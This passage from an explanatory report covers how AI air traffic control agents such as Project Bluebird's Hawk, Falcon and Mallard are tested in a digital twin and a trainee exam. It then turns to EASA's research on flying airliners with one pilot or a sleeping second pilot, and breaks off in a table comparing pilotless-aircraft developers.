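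Bainbridge saw no useful role for a person in failures that unfold within seconds. The response has to be automatic, and engineers should not build the system if they can't make that response reliable enough and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. In aviation, designers can often give the supervisor more time to respond by spacing aircraft more widely or having the AI act earlier. Where they can't, the safety assessment should assume no help from the supervisor, and the AI and its automatic backup should meet the safety target by themselves.

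## Testing an AI air traffic controller

If a human supervisor cannot step in quickly enough, the AI has to control traffic safely by itself, so that ability has to be tested. Project Bluebird, run by NATS, the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI) and the University of Exeter, is one of the best-documented attempts to do this. The project team builds AI agents, programs that watch an en-route sector and issue clearances, and tests them in simulation. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) places these agents between EASA's Levels 2 and 3.

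Much of the earlier research tested AI on a far simpler task. In a 2019 study by Marc Brittain and Peng Wei, all the aircraft flew at the same height and the agent could only change their speed. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) points out that many later studies also omitted climbs and descents, which are a large part of a controller's work. A high score on such a task is weak evidence that an agent could run a real sector.

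### A simulator built from real traffic

Bluebird tests its agents in a digital twin, a virtual copy of a real system that draws on data from the original. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a copy of the London Area Control Centre's airspace, built with NATS records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. A tester picks one or more of the airspace's 32 sectors for an agent to control, and recorded traffic plays out everywhere else. Once an aircraft enters the agent's sector, the software stops following the recording and calculates its path from the clearances the aircraft receives. A simulation of a single sector can run about 50 times faster than real time.

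Real aircraft can respond differently to the same clearance. The controller doesn't know an aircraft's exact weight, how its airline prefers to fly a descent, or how quickly the pilot will act. In the twin, a simple simulated pilot adds delays and can be set to misunderstand instructions. The agent receives a wind forecast, but not the separate "true" wind that moves the aircraft.

Climbs and descents vary most. The standard performance model, EUROCONTROL's BADA, makes the rate of climb proportional to (thrust − drag) × speed ÷ weight, and always gives the same answer for the same type of aircraft in the same conditions. For descents, the twin replaces BADA's drag at each altitude *h* with

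drag(*h*) = average drag(*h*) + α₁φ₁(*h*) + α₂φ₂(*h*) + …

The φ curves describe the main ways past descents differed from the average, and the α weights set how much of each difference a particular flight shows. The software estimates all of these from recorded flights and does the same for airspeed. It then draws random weights for each simulated flight, so two Boeing 737s with the same clearance descend differently, but both descents are physically possible.

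To check the result, the team compared simulated descents by the Boeing 737-800, the most common type in this airspace, with real descents not used to build the model. When both sets are ranked by duration and paired in order, the paired durations differ by an average of 32 seconds. The team has not set a pass mark for this measure.

The twin can also make a single best prediction for each flight. Over one week of traffic, its average error in the 737's rate of descent was 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for BADA. That is a large improvement, but an error of 566 feet per minute would put the aircraft more than 1,000 feet from its predicted height after two minutes, and 1,000 feet is the vertical separation minimum. The test week began on 1 July 2019, and the model's training data came from July to September of that year, so a regulator should ask for results from another season and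 a more recent year.

For exercises from NATS's training college, the twin uses different software that copies the college's simulator. In the three exercises the team later used to examine the agents, the average error was about a quarter of a nautical mile horizontally and less than 40 feet vertically. At least 92% of aircraft stayed within limits suggested by college instructors, and the team checked the rest by hand to make sure no conflict had appeared or disappeared.

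Keane and colleagues set out the evidence needed to claim that the twin is accurate enough for its purpose, but they do not yet make that claim. They list several gaps. For example, the twin has no holding patterns, treats "220 knots or more" as exactly 220, and simplifies the lower airspace around London's airports. An agent that performed well in the twin would still be untested on days when controllers have to put aircraft into holding stacks.

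### How the agents choose an instruction

Bluebird's simplest agent, Hawk, follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing controllers and instructors. One set of rules resolves conflicts, and another shortens routes and keeps aircraft at efficient heights. Hawk plans only its next clearance.

Falcon instead searches for a complete plan. It describes each aircraft's path as a list of waypoints and heights, makes random changes, keeps the better versions and repeats. It looks for paths that keep the aircraft apart and bring each one to its agreed exit point and height. When an aircraft enters the sector, Falcon works out which others its path affects, and which those affect in turn, then plans for all of them together.

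A third agent, Mallard, combines the two approaches by choosing from a list of standard controller techniques and simulating the result before it acts. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard's decision cycle. For example, suppose an eastbound airliner at 36,000 feet needs to descend to 30,000, and a westbound one on the same route needs to climb from 30,000 to 36,000.

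Mallard first gives each aircraft its most efficient path, ignoring other traffic. It then simulates the next hour several times, with different winds, slow pilot responses and 15 minutes of lost communication, during which each aircraft follows its last clearance. In the simulations, the two aircraft meet head-on at about 33,000 feet.

Mallard now tries its techniques in order. It could start the climb immediately and turn the westbound aircraft away two minutes later. This fails the lost-communication test, because the aircraft would keep climbing and the crew would never hear the instruction to turn. It could instead move both aircraft into the lanes on their left, each 3.5 nautical miles from the centre of the route, so that they pass 7 nautical miles apart. They would change height only once they were more than 5 nautical miles apart sideways.

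Mallard then simulates the whole sector again with the new plan. If the eastbound aircraft now comes too close to a third aircraft on a neighbouring route, Mallard either tries to solve that conflict in the same way or goes back and chooses a different technique for the first conflict. It issues clearances only when every aircraft passes every simulation, and it repeats the cycle every few seconds.

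This process leaves a record that a controller can follow, but the plan could be unsafe in situations Mallard doesn't simulate. Mallard also relies on fixed parallel lanes, which much of today's airspace lacks. So far, the evidence for Mallard comes from discussions with controllers and tests on simplified traffic.

Reinforcement-learning agents do most of this work in advance. The one that Carvell and colleagues trained is a small neural network that controls two aircraft. Every six seconds it receives ten numbers, including each aircraft's distance from its route and the distance between the two. It can turn either aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing. In training, it received penalties for straying from the route, for giving instructions too often and for letting the aircraft head towards each other. The last of these was

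(*d*/150 − 1) × e^(−(*m*/5)²)

where *d* is the current distance between the aircraft in nautical miles and *m* is the predicted distance at their closest point. Two aircraft that are 60 nautical miles apart and will pass within 2 of each other score −0.51. A turn that widens the pass to 10 nautical miles improves the score to −0.01. The network learned which turns keep the total penalty low over 32 million steps, or about six years of simulated time.

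An early version of the agent, which had no penalty for frequent instructions, issued an average of 113 instructions in half an hour to steer two aircraft along their routes. Adding the penalty and merging repeated small turns into larger ones reduced this to about seven. In a head-on conflict, the trained agent kept the aircraft 18 nautical miles apart, which is safe, but few busy sectors have that much room to spare. The agent could not change the aircraft's height in this test, although a 1,000-foot change might have been the simplest solution.

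A trained network can respond almost instantly, whereas a search may take longer as traffic grows. But the network gives the next turn without a plan that anyone can inspect. Its training also treats safety as one penalty among several, so a developer has to check that the agent never lets aircraft pass too close together for the sake of a better score elsewhere. Falcon's developers can instead require every plan to keep aircraft separated.

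### Hawk and Falcon take the trainees' exam

New NATS controllers start with a five-month course, with about 30 practice exercises in a simulated sector called Medway. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted the course's final practical exam to test AI agents, after a year of workshops with controllers and instructors. The course follows legal requirements that the UK CAA enforces, so the exam was not designed to suit the agents.

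Each agent controlled traffic in three half-hour exercises that its developers had not seen. An instructor watched each exercise and wrote a report grading four competencies on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then read the reports and rated each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. An agent had to be satisfactory in all four to pass. There was no numerical pass mark. A small isolated error would probably not fail an agent, but a repeated flaw could.

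The team also checked whether instructors graded software consistently. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. This was much better than chance, and the instructors were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading people. They still differed enough to justify having a separate assessor make the final decision.

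| Competency | What the assessor looks for | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keeps aircraft apart, and makes sure they will stay apart | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Gives effective, timely instructions | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Anticipates traffic and prepares for it | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
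| Coordination | Hands aircraft over as agreed with the next sector | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Neither agent passed. In January, three of Hawk's aircraft missed their agreed exit heights, and the assessor thought its plans were too short-term. The developers changed Hawk's rules so that it detected conflicts earlier and positioned aircraft in advance. In August, every aircraft left at the right height.

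The safety failures are the most useful result, because a test that counted only actual losses of separation would have missed them. Neither agent let any aircraft get too close to another, but the assessor found six cases in which Hawk had failed to ensure separation, as well as one unsafe clearance. To ensure separation, NATS teaches trainees that each clearance should keep aircraft safe even if no further instruction follows. For example, a controller might let one aircraft climb through another's height because the forecast shows them passing 6 nautical miles apart, but a stronger wind or a slow pilot could make that gap too small. It is safer to stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the two have passed.

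Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk as close to a passing grade after August. It had satisfied three of the four competencies but had failed the most important one twice. Hawk also appears to have taken the same three exercises both times, and its developers had used the detailed reports from January to improve it. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to those exercises. NATS has 12 versions of the assessment, so a future trial could use new ones.

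In a later study, controllers who watched the agents at work also doubted the agents' technique. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hawk treated one aircraft as a threat because it was catching up with another at 12 knots. At that speed it would need 25 minutes to gain 5 nautical miles. The controllers also could not understand why Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have returned to its own route. Falcon displayed complete plans, but the controllers found them a lot to interpret. These findings are preliminary, but they suggest that excessive caution and unnecessary instructions could make users lose trust in an agent even if it keeps aircraft apart.

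### What passing the exam would show

Before getting a controller's licence, a human trainee who passes this exam must take advanced courses and then spend months handling live traffic beside an instructor who can take over. The college can also assume that the trainee has abilities the exam doesn't measure, because almost any adult can recognise fear in a pilot's voice, suspect that a strange radar label is wrong or call a supervisor when they can't handle a situation.

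Nobody can assume any of this about an agent. If a pilot reported smoke in the cabin, Hawk would not receive the message, because it exchanges only a fixed set of data and instructions with the simulator. The adapted exam also left out communication and "human factors", which includes how a trainee recovers from mistakes. The agents therefore did not have to check readbacks, confirm an aircraft's identity or wait for a free moment on the radio. A human trainee has to show competence in radio work before moving on. For an agent, whatever was left out needs a separate test, or a person must keep doing it.

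The sample was also small. Each attempt lasted 90 minutes in total, and by the earlier 3/*n* rule, 90 minutes without a loss of separation is consistent with a true rate of two an hour. A weakness would also matter more in an agent than in a trainee, because every sector using the same software would share it.

Failing the exam is therefore stronger evidence than passing it would be. An agent is ready for more realistic trials only once it has passed.

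Unlike a human candidate, software can take the exam thousands of times. At 50 times normal speed, a half-hour exercise takes 36 seconds. Testers could run all 12 versions with different winds, aircraft weights and pilot delays. Instructors couldn't watch every run, so Bluebird has developed an automatic measure of whether aircraft would stay separated without further instructions. Instructors could grade a sample of runs to check whether this measure agrees with their judgement.

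### From recorded traffic to live shadowing

After testing in an artificial sector, the next step is to replay recorded traffic. An agent manages a real sector's traffic from a particular day, and testers compare its clearances, fuel use and handovers with those of the controllers who worked that day. Bluebird's goal is for agents to match experienced controllers on most measures and to maintain separation every time. This stage can show whether an agent copes with a real sector's routes and traffic mixes on the sampled days.

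However, the neighbouring controllers in recorded traffic cannot react if the agent delays a handover or sends an aircraft out at an awkward height. The twin also lets people control the sectors around the agent, which would test its effect on its neighbours more realistically. Records can also be wrong. Keane and colleagues found that some "descend when ready" clearances were recorded as "descend now", which would make simulated aircraft descend too early. They correct these using the delay visible on radar.

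In shadow operation, the agent receives live data while controllers handle the real traffic, and pilots do not receive its decisions. By January 2026, Bluebird had access to a live data feed but was still developing the software to use it. The project aims to run what it calls the world's first live shadow trial of a sector, followed by trials in which several agents control several sectors.

Live data can arrive late, contain gaps or change after the agent has used it. The agent must also use forecast winds, whereas simulations of past days can use better estimates made afterwards. Shadowing would show how often these problems occur and whether the agent detects when traffic is outside its operational design domain. It would also expose the agent to any unusual situations that arose, although there might be few serious ones even in a long trial.

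The agent's decisions are harder to judge in a shadow trial because the aircraft follow the controller's instructions. Suppose the agent would resolve a conflict by turning an aircraft left, but the controller tells the pilot to climb. The climb removes the conflict, so if the agent keeps working with the real traffic, nobody learns whether the left turn would have worked. The twin can instead simulate the left turn and its results, but the simulation becomes less like the real sector with every further instruction.

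Two good controllers may solve the same conflict differently, so an agent that disagrees with the controller is not necessarily wrong. In a fair trial, other controllers could judge both solutions without knowing which came from the software. Testers should also record conflicts that the agent missed or noticed too late. Even an excellent result would not show how pilots respond to the agent's instructions or how well a supervisor catches its errors. Testing these requires simulations with people and, eventually, carefully limited live use.

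### Language models and other trials

Hawk and Falcon decide where aircraft should go but do not talk to pilots. Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, tested roughly the opposite skill, replying to pilots. They transcribed the radio conversation from a light aircraft's tour of San Francisco Bay, gave nine language models the pilot's 36 transmissions one at a time, and compared each reply with what the real controller had said. They generated 540 conversations in all, varying the instructions and information the models received.

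The models sounded like controllers but often got the operational content wrong. A complete example from another flight helped, but more detailed instructions generally did not. The longest instructions gave the worst results when the models had to build on their own earlier replies, because mistakes accumulated. In one case, a model had answered "Roger" so often that it failed to end the radar service and hand the pilot over to the next controller. When the researchers replaced its earlier replies with the real controller's, it gave the correct handover and frequency.

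This pattern is worrying in a job where each instruction depends on earlier ones. But the evidence is limited, because every model handled the same flight and the pilot's lines were fixed, so the pilot could not question a mistake. Six of the nine models were small or medium-sized open models, and stronger ones may do better. None of the models had to keep aircraft apart.

In 2024, Justas Andriuškevičius and Junzi Sun of Delft University of Technology tested a language model's ability to resolve conflicts between aircraft. Their agent could read a simulator's traffic data and issue commands, and its best version resolved 119 of 120 conflicts, with up to four aircraft at a time. These were short, isolated problems, so the result is little evidence that the agent could run a sector for a whole shift. It does suggest that language models need separate tests for radio conversation and conflict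 resolution.

EUROCONTROL's ARGOS prototype may be closer to operational use than any of these. Carvell and colleagues call it the closest anyone has come to automating controllers' decisions, but it was not yet in operation when they wrote, and it uses rules of thumb instead of machine learning. The Bluebird exam, the best human assessment of AI controllers so far, did not test a machine-learning agent either, so it gives no direct evidence of how one would perform.

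### Emergencies, radio failure and neighbouring sectors

The missing evidence mostly concerns situations where a controller's judgement matters most. Bluebird removes emergency, military and police flights from its real-world data. Testers can create a radio failure, a loss of cabin pressure or an aircraft entering the sector without permission, but must set up each one by hand. The objectives assessed in the trainee exam did not specifically include emergencies.

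Mallard's simulation of lost communication is a good start, because it rejects plans that depend on a later instruction. But the simulated aircraft continue with their last clearance for 15 minutes. Under ICAO's rules for radar airspace, a crew whose radio has failed generally keeps the last assigned height and speed for seven minutes and then follows the filed flight plan. A real aircraft could therefore start climbing while the simulated one is still flying level. A full test would include the switch to the flight plan, as well as a failure of the controller's own transmitter, which would cut off every aircraft in the sector at once.

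Coordination was also easier in the exam than in real work. The exercises fixed the exit heights in advance and did not include negotiating with neighbouring sectors to resolve a conflict. When a human controller sees that an aircraft will miss its agreed height, they can call the next sector and arrange another. An agent that cannot do this may force an aircraft into an unsuitable climb, or pass the problem on. Two agents in neighbouring sectors could pass the same problem back and forth. Trials in single sectors cannot reveal that, so a provider needs evidence from several connected sectors, some under human control, before it relies on an agent in any of them.

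## Judging proposals to take pilots out of the cockpit

Manufacturers have proposed several ways to fly large aircraft with fewer pilots, and people often call all of them "single-pilot flying". An assessor has to distinguish between them, because evidence that supports one may be of little use in judging another.

In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), two pilots would be aboard, but one could sleep during the cruise while the other flew alone. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), only one pilot would be aboard. A third proposal would give that pilot a remote colleague at a ground station. In the fourth, nobody aboard would fly the aircraft, and a person on the ground would supervise it, perhaps along with several other aircraft.

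| Proposal | Pilots at the controls in cruise | Pilots at the controls for landing | Who or what takes over if the pilot flying collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| eMCO | One | Two | The other pilot, after waking up |
| SiPO | One | One | Automation, or a trained person from the cabin |
| SiPO with a remote pilot | One, with help from the ground | One, with help from the ground | The remote pilot, if the data link works |
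| Remote supervision only | None aboard | None aboard | The aircraft already flies itself |

European rules generally require two pilots on commercial flights by jets and by other aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. US airline rules also require at least two. On very long flights, airlines carry one or two extra pilots so that two can stay at the controls while the others rest. eMCO might allow a crew of two to fly some of these routes.

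Pilots already spend short periods alone at the controls. European guidance allows "controlled rest", in which one pilot naps for up to 45 minutes and then takes 20 minutes to wake up fully. An eMCO rest period would last 120 to 150 minutes, according to *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025).

### What the second pilot does

An autopilot already does most of the handling in cruise, so better automated control would replace little of what the second pilot contributes, much of which is cross-checking. After an engine failure, for example, one pilot identifies the failed engine and the other confirms it before either shuts anything down. An aircraft system could check some predictable actions, but Rutten and colleagues concluded that current technology cannot check every task and decision. A lone pilot would have to check their own work and may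 misread a situation the same way the second time.

The second pilot also shares the workload. During a diversion to another airport, one pilot can fly and talk to controllers while the other checks the weather and calculates the landing distance. Two people are more likely than one to notice faults that trigger no alert, such as a wrong position caused by false GPS signals. If one pilot falls ill, the other can land the plane.

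Two pilots do not catch every error. In January 1989, the crew of a British Midland Boeing 737 shut down the working engine instead of the damaged one, and 47 people died when the aircraft crashed near Kegworth in England. A fair assessment therefore compares a new system with how well real crews catch errors, not with perfect cross-checking.

Some of the second pilot's functions are not on any checklist. Pilots keep each other company on dull night flights, and junior pilots learn from senior ones. A second pilot also allows the first to go to the toilet and provides some protection against deliberate harm. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard. An eMCO flight would leave one pilot alone for much longer than a toilet break does. A system that let someone on the ground override a pilot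 could help in a case like Germanwings, but it would also give attackers a new target.

### What the medical-risk calculation leaves out

Aviation doctors have a way to put a number on one of these functions. Under the "1% rule", which Stuart Mitchell and Anthony Evans discussed in a 2004 paper, an airline pilot's risk of sudden incapacitation should not exceed 1% a year. The justification has three steps:

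1. A year has 8,760 hours, or roughly 10,000, so a risk of 1% a year is about one in a million per hour.
2. Incapacitation is most dangerous near the ground, during about 10% of flight time. That leaves a risk of one in 10 million per hour.
3. The other pilot fails to recover the aircraft in one of every 100 such events. The risk of an accident is therefore one in a billion per hour.

This is 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁹, which matches the limit regulators set for a catastrophic failure of aircraft equipment.

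With only one pilot aboard and no backup, the last factor rises from 0.01 to 1. The second factor also rises to 1, because someone eventually has to land the aircraft even if the pilot collapses during cruise. The result is 10⁻⁶, or one accident per million hours, 1,000 times the original rate. To return to one in a billion, an automatic backup could fail in no more than one of every 1,000 incapacitations, which is stricter than what the rule assumes for a human colleague. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this would take 3,000 realistic tests without a failure. That is feasible in a simulator, but the tests would have to include collapses in bad weather, with damaged equipment, and with the pilot slumped over the controls.

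For eMCO, the three original factors stay the same because both pilots are awake for take-off and landing. But the rule leaves out the cruise on the assumption that a second pilot has plenty of time to take over, so the calculation needs another term if that pilot is asleep. If one pilot flies alone for half of a long flight, the extra risk is 10⁻⁶ × 0.5 × *p*, where *p* is the chance that nobody recovers the aircraft. To add no more than one accident per billion hours, *p* must be at most one in 500. It must account for the sensor missing the collapse, the alarm failing to wake the second pilot, and that pilot being unable to reach the cockpit or too groggy to fly. Nobody has measured *p* for a complete eMCO system.

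Accident records illustrate the second pilot's value. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites US data for 1980 to 1989. Scheduled airlines had 51 pilot incapacitations, and the other pilot landed safely each time. Charter and other on-demand operators had 32, with 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. But 51 safe landings are consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 6%, so they do not confirm the rule's figure of one in 100. The charter aircraft also lacked modern automation, including the emergency landing systems now available on some small aircraft.

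The 1% rule also concerns sudden, complete incapacitation, but partial impairment is far more common. In a survey for the same project, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, which is 2,000 times the rule's rate of one per million hours. The survey did not define the term, and pilots probably counted many tired colleagues who could still have flown safely. Putting this rate into the formula would be meaningless, but it suggests that a backup designed only for heart attacks would miss most cases of impairment.

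Some pilots with medical conditions are allowed to fly only with a second qualified pilot, because that pilot reduces the risk. They could not fly alone, so single-pilot operations would reduce the supply of pilots as well as the demand for them.

### How EASA's researchers studied eMCO

EASA commissioned the most detailed public study of these proposals from a group led by NLR, the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The central test was an equivalent level of safety, meaning the new way of operating must be at least as safe as the one it replaces. The researchers first described how two pilots handle a series of situations, from routine radio calls to fires, and then worked out what would change in each if one pilot were asleep. They drew on published research, industry interviews, a pilot survey and two simulator experiments.

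The first experiment was on sleep inertia, the grogginess and impaired thinking that follow waking. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"*, tested five crews in an Airbus A320 simulator in Braunschweig, Germany. The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours' sleep. At 6:30 the first officer settled down to sleep in the cockpit seat, wearing sensors that recorded brain activity, while the captain flew alone.

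Two crews completed the planned rest period of two and a half hours, and their first officers slept for an average of 99 minutes. The other three captains had to wake the first officer after 67 minutes because the destination airport had closed, and three minutes later an engine caught fire. In the two cases with sleep recordings, the first officers had been awake for about four minutes when the fire started.

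All three of these crews dealt with the fire. They pushed the engine's fire button after an average of 1.0 minutes, compared with 0.9 for the crews that had finished their rest period. But one of the three woken first officers judged himself unfit to act, so his captain did both jobs. Clearing the fire warning, which was not an urgent step, took the interrupted crews longer, 6.1 minutes against 2.3, largely because one crew needed 11.

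The captains may have been a bigger concern than the people they woke. Four of the five reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. Some avoided moving or calling the cabin so as not to disturb their sleeping colleague. The experiment also banned coffee and snacks, which probably made the fatigue worse.

The researchers had planned for ten crews, each flying both versions, but ten months of recruiting unpaid volunteers produced only five, too few for statistical tests. No crew flew the same route with both pilots awake, so it is unclear how much of the fatigue came from being alone and how much from a 3 a.m. start. The pilots whose sleep was recorded also woke from light sleep, and waking from deep sleep in the middle of the night would probably be harder. The experiment measured speed, but sleep inertia affects accuracy more.

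### Nine crews choose where to divert

The second experiment, reported in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025), concerned decisions. In September 2024, nine crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. The captain left the cockpit to "rest" while a less senior pilot flew alone. After returning, the captain was supposed to do nothing for 15 minutes, to allow for sleep inertia.

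In one scenario, a passenger fell ill on the way from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, seemed to improve, and then became critical. Meanwhile, the weather at Lisbon, the obvious place to land, worsened until the airport closed. Some pilots called the captain for help within about five minutes of the first report from the cabin, while others waited nearly half an hour. In the other scenario, a hydraulic system overheated over the North Atlantic, and a second one failed just as the captain returned.

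Most of the lone pilots could manage the workload, and the A350's displays helped crews understand the hydraulic failures. Choosing an airport was harder. In 8 of the 18 runs, the lone pilot decided where to divert without waiting for the captain to return fully, and the crew later changed 4 of those decisions. One pilot headed for Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed, and realised only when he briefed the captain.

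Waiting was risky too. One pilot, with both hydraulic systems failing and a warning to land as soon as possible, kept flying towards Iceland and away from the airports in Britain until the captain could join the decision. In five of the nine medical scenarios, captains broke the waiting rule by starting to enter data or discuss decisions before their 15 minutes were up. Several pilots called the fixed wait artificial, and few captains seem likely to wait quietly during an emergency.

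These results are good evidence that second pilots correct real mistakes, but they do not show how often. The captains had not slept, and everyone knew the rest period would end early. The study also did not compare the crews with pairs who had stayed together throughout, who might also have changed their minds. Some participants requested a system that proposes alternate airports based on weather and landing performance, and the airport errors suggest it would be useful. It would also help today's crews.

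### Why the study could not show equivalent safety

The final report on eMCO combined these experiments with the other research and found several gaps, including how to detect incapacitation. In an old simulator study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation, with times between 30 seconds and 4 minutes. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could measure every aspect of incapacitation or impairment. Cameras can track drooping eyelids, but sunglasses and changing light may interfere. An algorithm that looks for illogical inputs has little data in cruise, when a healthy pilot may make no inputs for long periods. A cabin crew member could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but would notice a problem much more slowly than a colleague in the next seat, and many cargo aircraft have no cabin crew.

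The other pilot may be groggy for up to 35 minutes after being woken (sleep inertia), and people judge their own grogginess poorly. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the situation and put on a mask in that time.

Toilet breaks are an obstacle too. Healthy pilots take one about every two hours on average, but the lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours. A pilot who could not wait would have to wake the other pilot, who would then be in charge while still groggy. The researchers found no technical or procedural substitute for cross-checking.

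In June 2025, EASA announced that an equivalent level of safety between eMCO and two-pilot flying "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". The agency said this finding was based on current cockpits and subject to the limits of the research. Manufacturers had described some of the equipment they planned to add, but had not given the researchers enough detail to judge it. According to the minutes of a stakeholder meeting, the project team also decided against simulating incapacitation, which would have needed an actor to play a pilot.

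The study therefore showed that the proposers of eMCO had not made their case. Since they are asking to remove a safeguard, that is enough reason for a regulator to say no for now. The study did not show that every form of eMCO is unsafe, or measure how far it falls short.

People can disagree about the right baseline for judging eMCO. Many pilots in the project's survey said they had fallen asleep in the cockpit or seen a colleague do so. Supporters of eMCO can reasonably argue that planned rest, with equipment to monitor the pilot who stays awake, might be safer than two exhausted pilots dozing off without warning. The study could not determine whether eMCO would reduce fatigue overall. To settle this, a trial would have to compare eMCO crews with ordinary crews, including those that use controlled rest, on the same overnight routes.

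### One pilot for the whole flight, with or without help

For single-pilot operations, Rutten and colleagues found that the aircraft would have to detect the pilot's incapacitation almost instantly near the ground and then be able to complete the flight. In practice, it would have to be able to fly without a pilot. The pilot aboard would spend most of the time monitoring and would make the decisions that the automation could not.

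Single-pilot flying seems to be more than a modest step towards pilotless aircraft. A manufacturer would have to develop most of the technology for a pilotless airliner, and the airline would still have to pay and train a pilot. That pilot would have the out-of-the-loop problem for the whole flight, with no colleague to help. In a review of mental fatigue in the cockpit, Hamann and colleagues (2026) also warn that the risk of fatigue rises when a lone pilot supervises a highly automated aircraft.

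Small jets such as the HondaJet can already fly with one pilot, but regulators accept a higher accident risk for small aircraft, partly because they carry few people. An airliner can carry 10 to 100 times as many, so allowing one pilot in today's airliners without other changes would fail the test of equivalent safety. Airlines could also train someone in the cabin, such as a flight attendant, to serve as a backup. They would then have to keep that person's flying skills current and put a trained backup on every flight, which would offset part of the saving from removing the second pilot.

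A remote pilot could share the work and take over in an emergency. But if each remote pilot helped only one flight from start to finish, the airline would employ as many pilots as before and add a data link that could fail. The airline would save by sharing one remote pilot among several flights. Suppose each flight needs half an hour of undivided attention once every 100 hours, and one person covers ten flights. If the flights' problems were independent, two or more flights would need help at once for only about one minute in every 15 hours.

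Problems on different flights are often not independent. If one remote pilot supervises ten flights, a storm, a closed airport or a faulty software update could affect all ten at once. The pilot may also have to deal with an unfamiliar problem after hours of boredom. An assessor should therefore ask how many flights a remote pilot can handle in the worst hour of the year, not in an average one.

The link to a remote pilot needs protection against failure, jamming and hostile control. If it fails while the pilot on board is ill, the aircraft must land itself or it will crash. A remote pilot can improve decisions in unusual situations, but the aircraft still needs reliable automation on board.

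### How unions, manufacturers and regulators responded

Pilots' unions welcomed the study. The European Cockpit Association approved of EASA's more cautious approach, as Dubois reported in *Pilot Union Praises EASA's Warier Approach To Single-Pilot Operations*. A union statement carried in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* attributed the push for smaller crews to commercial interests. Unions also have an interest in the outcome, since their members' jobs are at stake. Neither side's motives determine whether smaller crews are safe, but the unions' objections about fatigue, incapacitation and cross-checking match the researchers' findings.

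Airbus has been among the main supporters of eMCO. In 2021 Reuters reported that it was working with the airline Cathay Pacific to allow a single pilot at the controls of the A350 during cruise, with a first service possible in 2025. A 2022 Airbus presentation said the aircraft should detect drowsiness, reduce workload, help with system failures and allow a safe toilet break, among other things. These aims cover several of the gaps that the study identified, but the researchers could not credit Airbus with solutions they had not seen. Companies may have good commercial reasons for keeping such work secret, but they cannot then expect an independent study to support their case.

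The financial case is also less certain than the union statement suggests. The final eMCO report projected equipment and training costs but no economic benefit, assuming that regulators would keep the present limits on pilots' duty hours. Longer duty periods might change that, so a proposal for eMCO could come with a request to relax fatigue rules. A regulator should assess the two together.

EASA had signalled caution before the study ended. In January 2025 it moved its target for a decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030, according to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. AINonline's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) pointed out that the June result was no surprise, because EASA's January safety plan had also said that cockpits would have to change first.

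EASA has shifted its attention to what it calls the "smart cockpit", which would reduce workload, monitor the crew's performance and alertness, detect incapacitation and protect against security threats. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* also lists automatic safety backups. EASA is preparing special conditions for such equipment and wants its value demonstrated with two pilots aboard before anyone uses it to justify removing one.

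Introducing better equipment before reducing crews is sensible, because passengers benefit from the equipment even if crews never shrink. But good results from a smart cockpit with two pilots wouldn't show that it is safe with one, since some of the credit may belong to the second pilot. Airlines would need to record which errors the equipment caught first, which the other pilot caught first, and which only the other pilot caught. The last group is the best guide to what would happen without that pilot.

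EASA continued its work on AI rules in 2026, but those rules would not authorise smaller crews. Comments on its first proposal closed in March, and the agency had not published its responses by about September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The proposal covers AI that assists or teams with humans, so it would not cover a learned system that took over from an incapacitated pilot with nobody left to supervise it. EASA expects to publish a fully revised European safety plan towards the end of 2026, and any change to the 2030 date could appear there.

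### Aircraft with nobody aboard to fly them

Some companies are developing aircraft that need no pilot aboard, without first moving to a smaller crew. Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, is adding automation to the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine aircraft widely used for cargo. Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, is building a four-passenger electric air taxi. EHang, a Chinese company, makes a two-seat electric aircraft for short flights and sightseeing.

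| | Reliable Robotics | Wisk | EHang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Cargo in a converted Caravan | Air taxi for four passengers | Short flights for two passengers |
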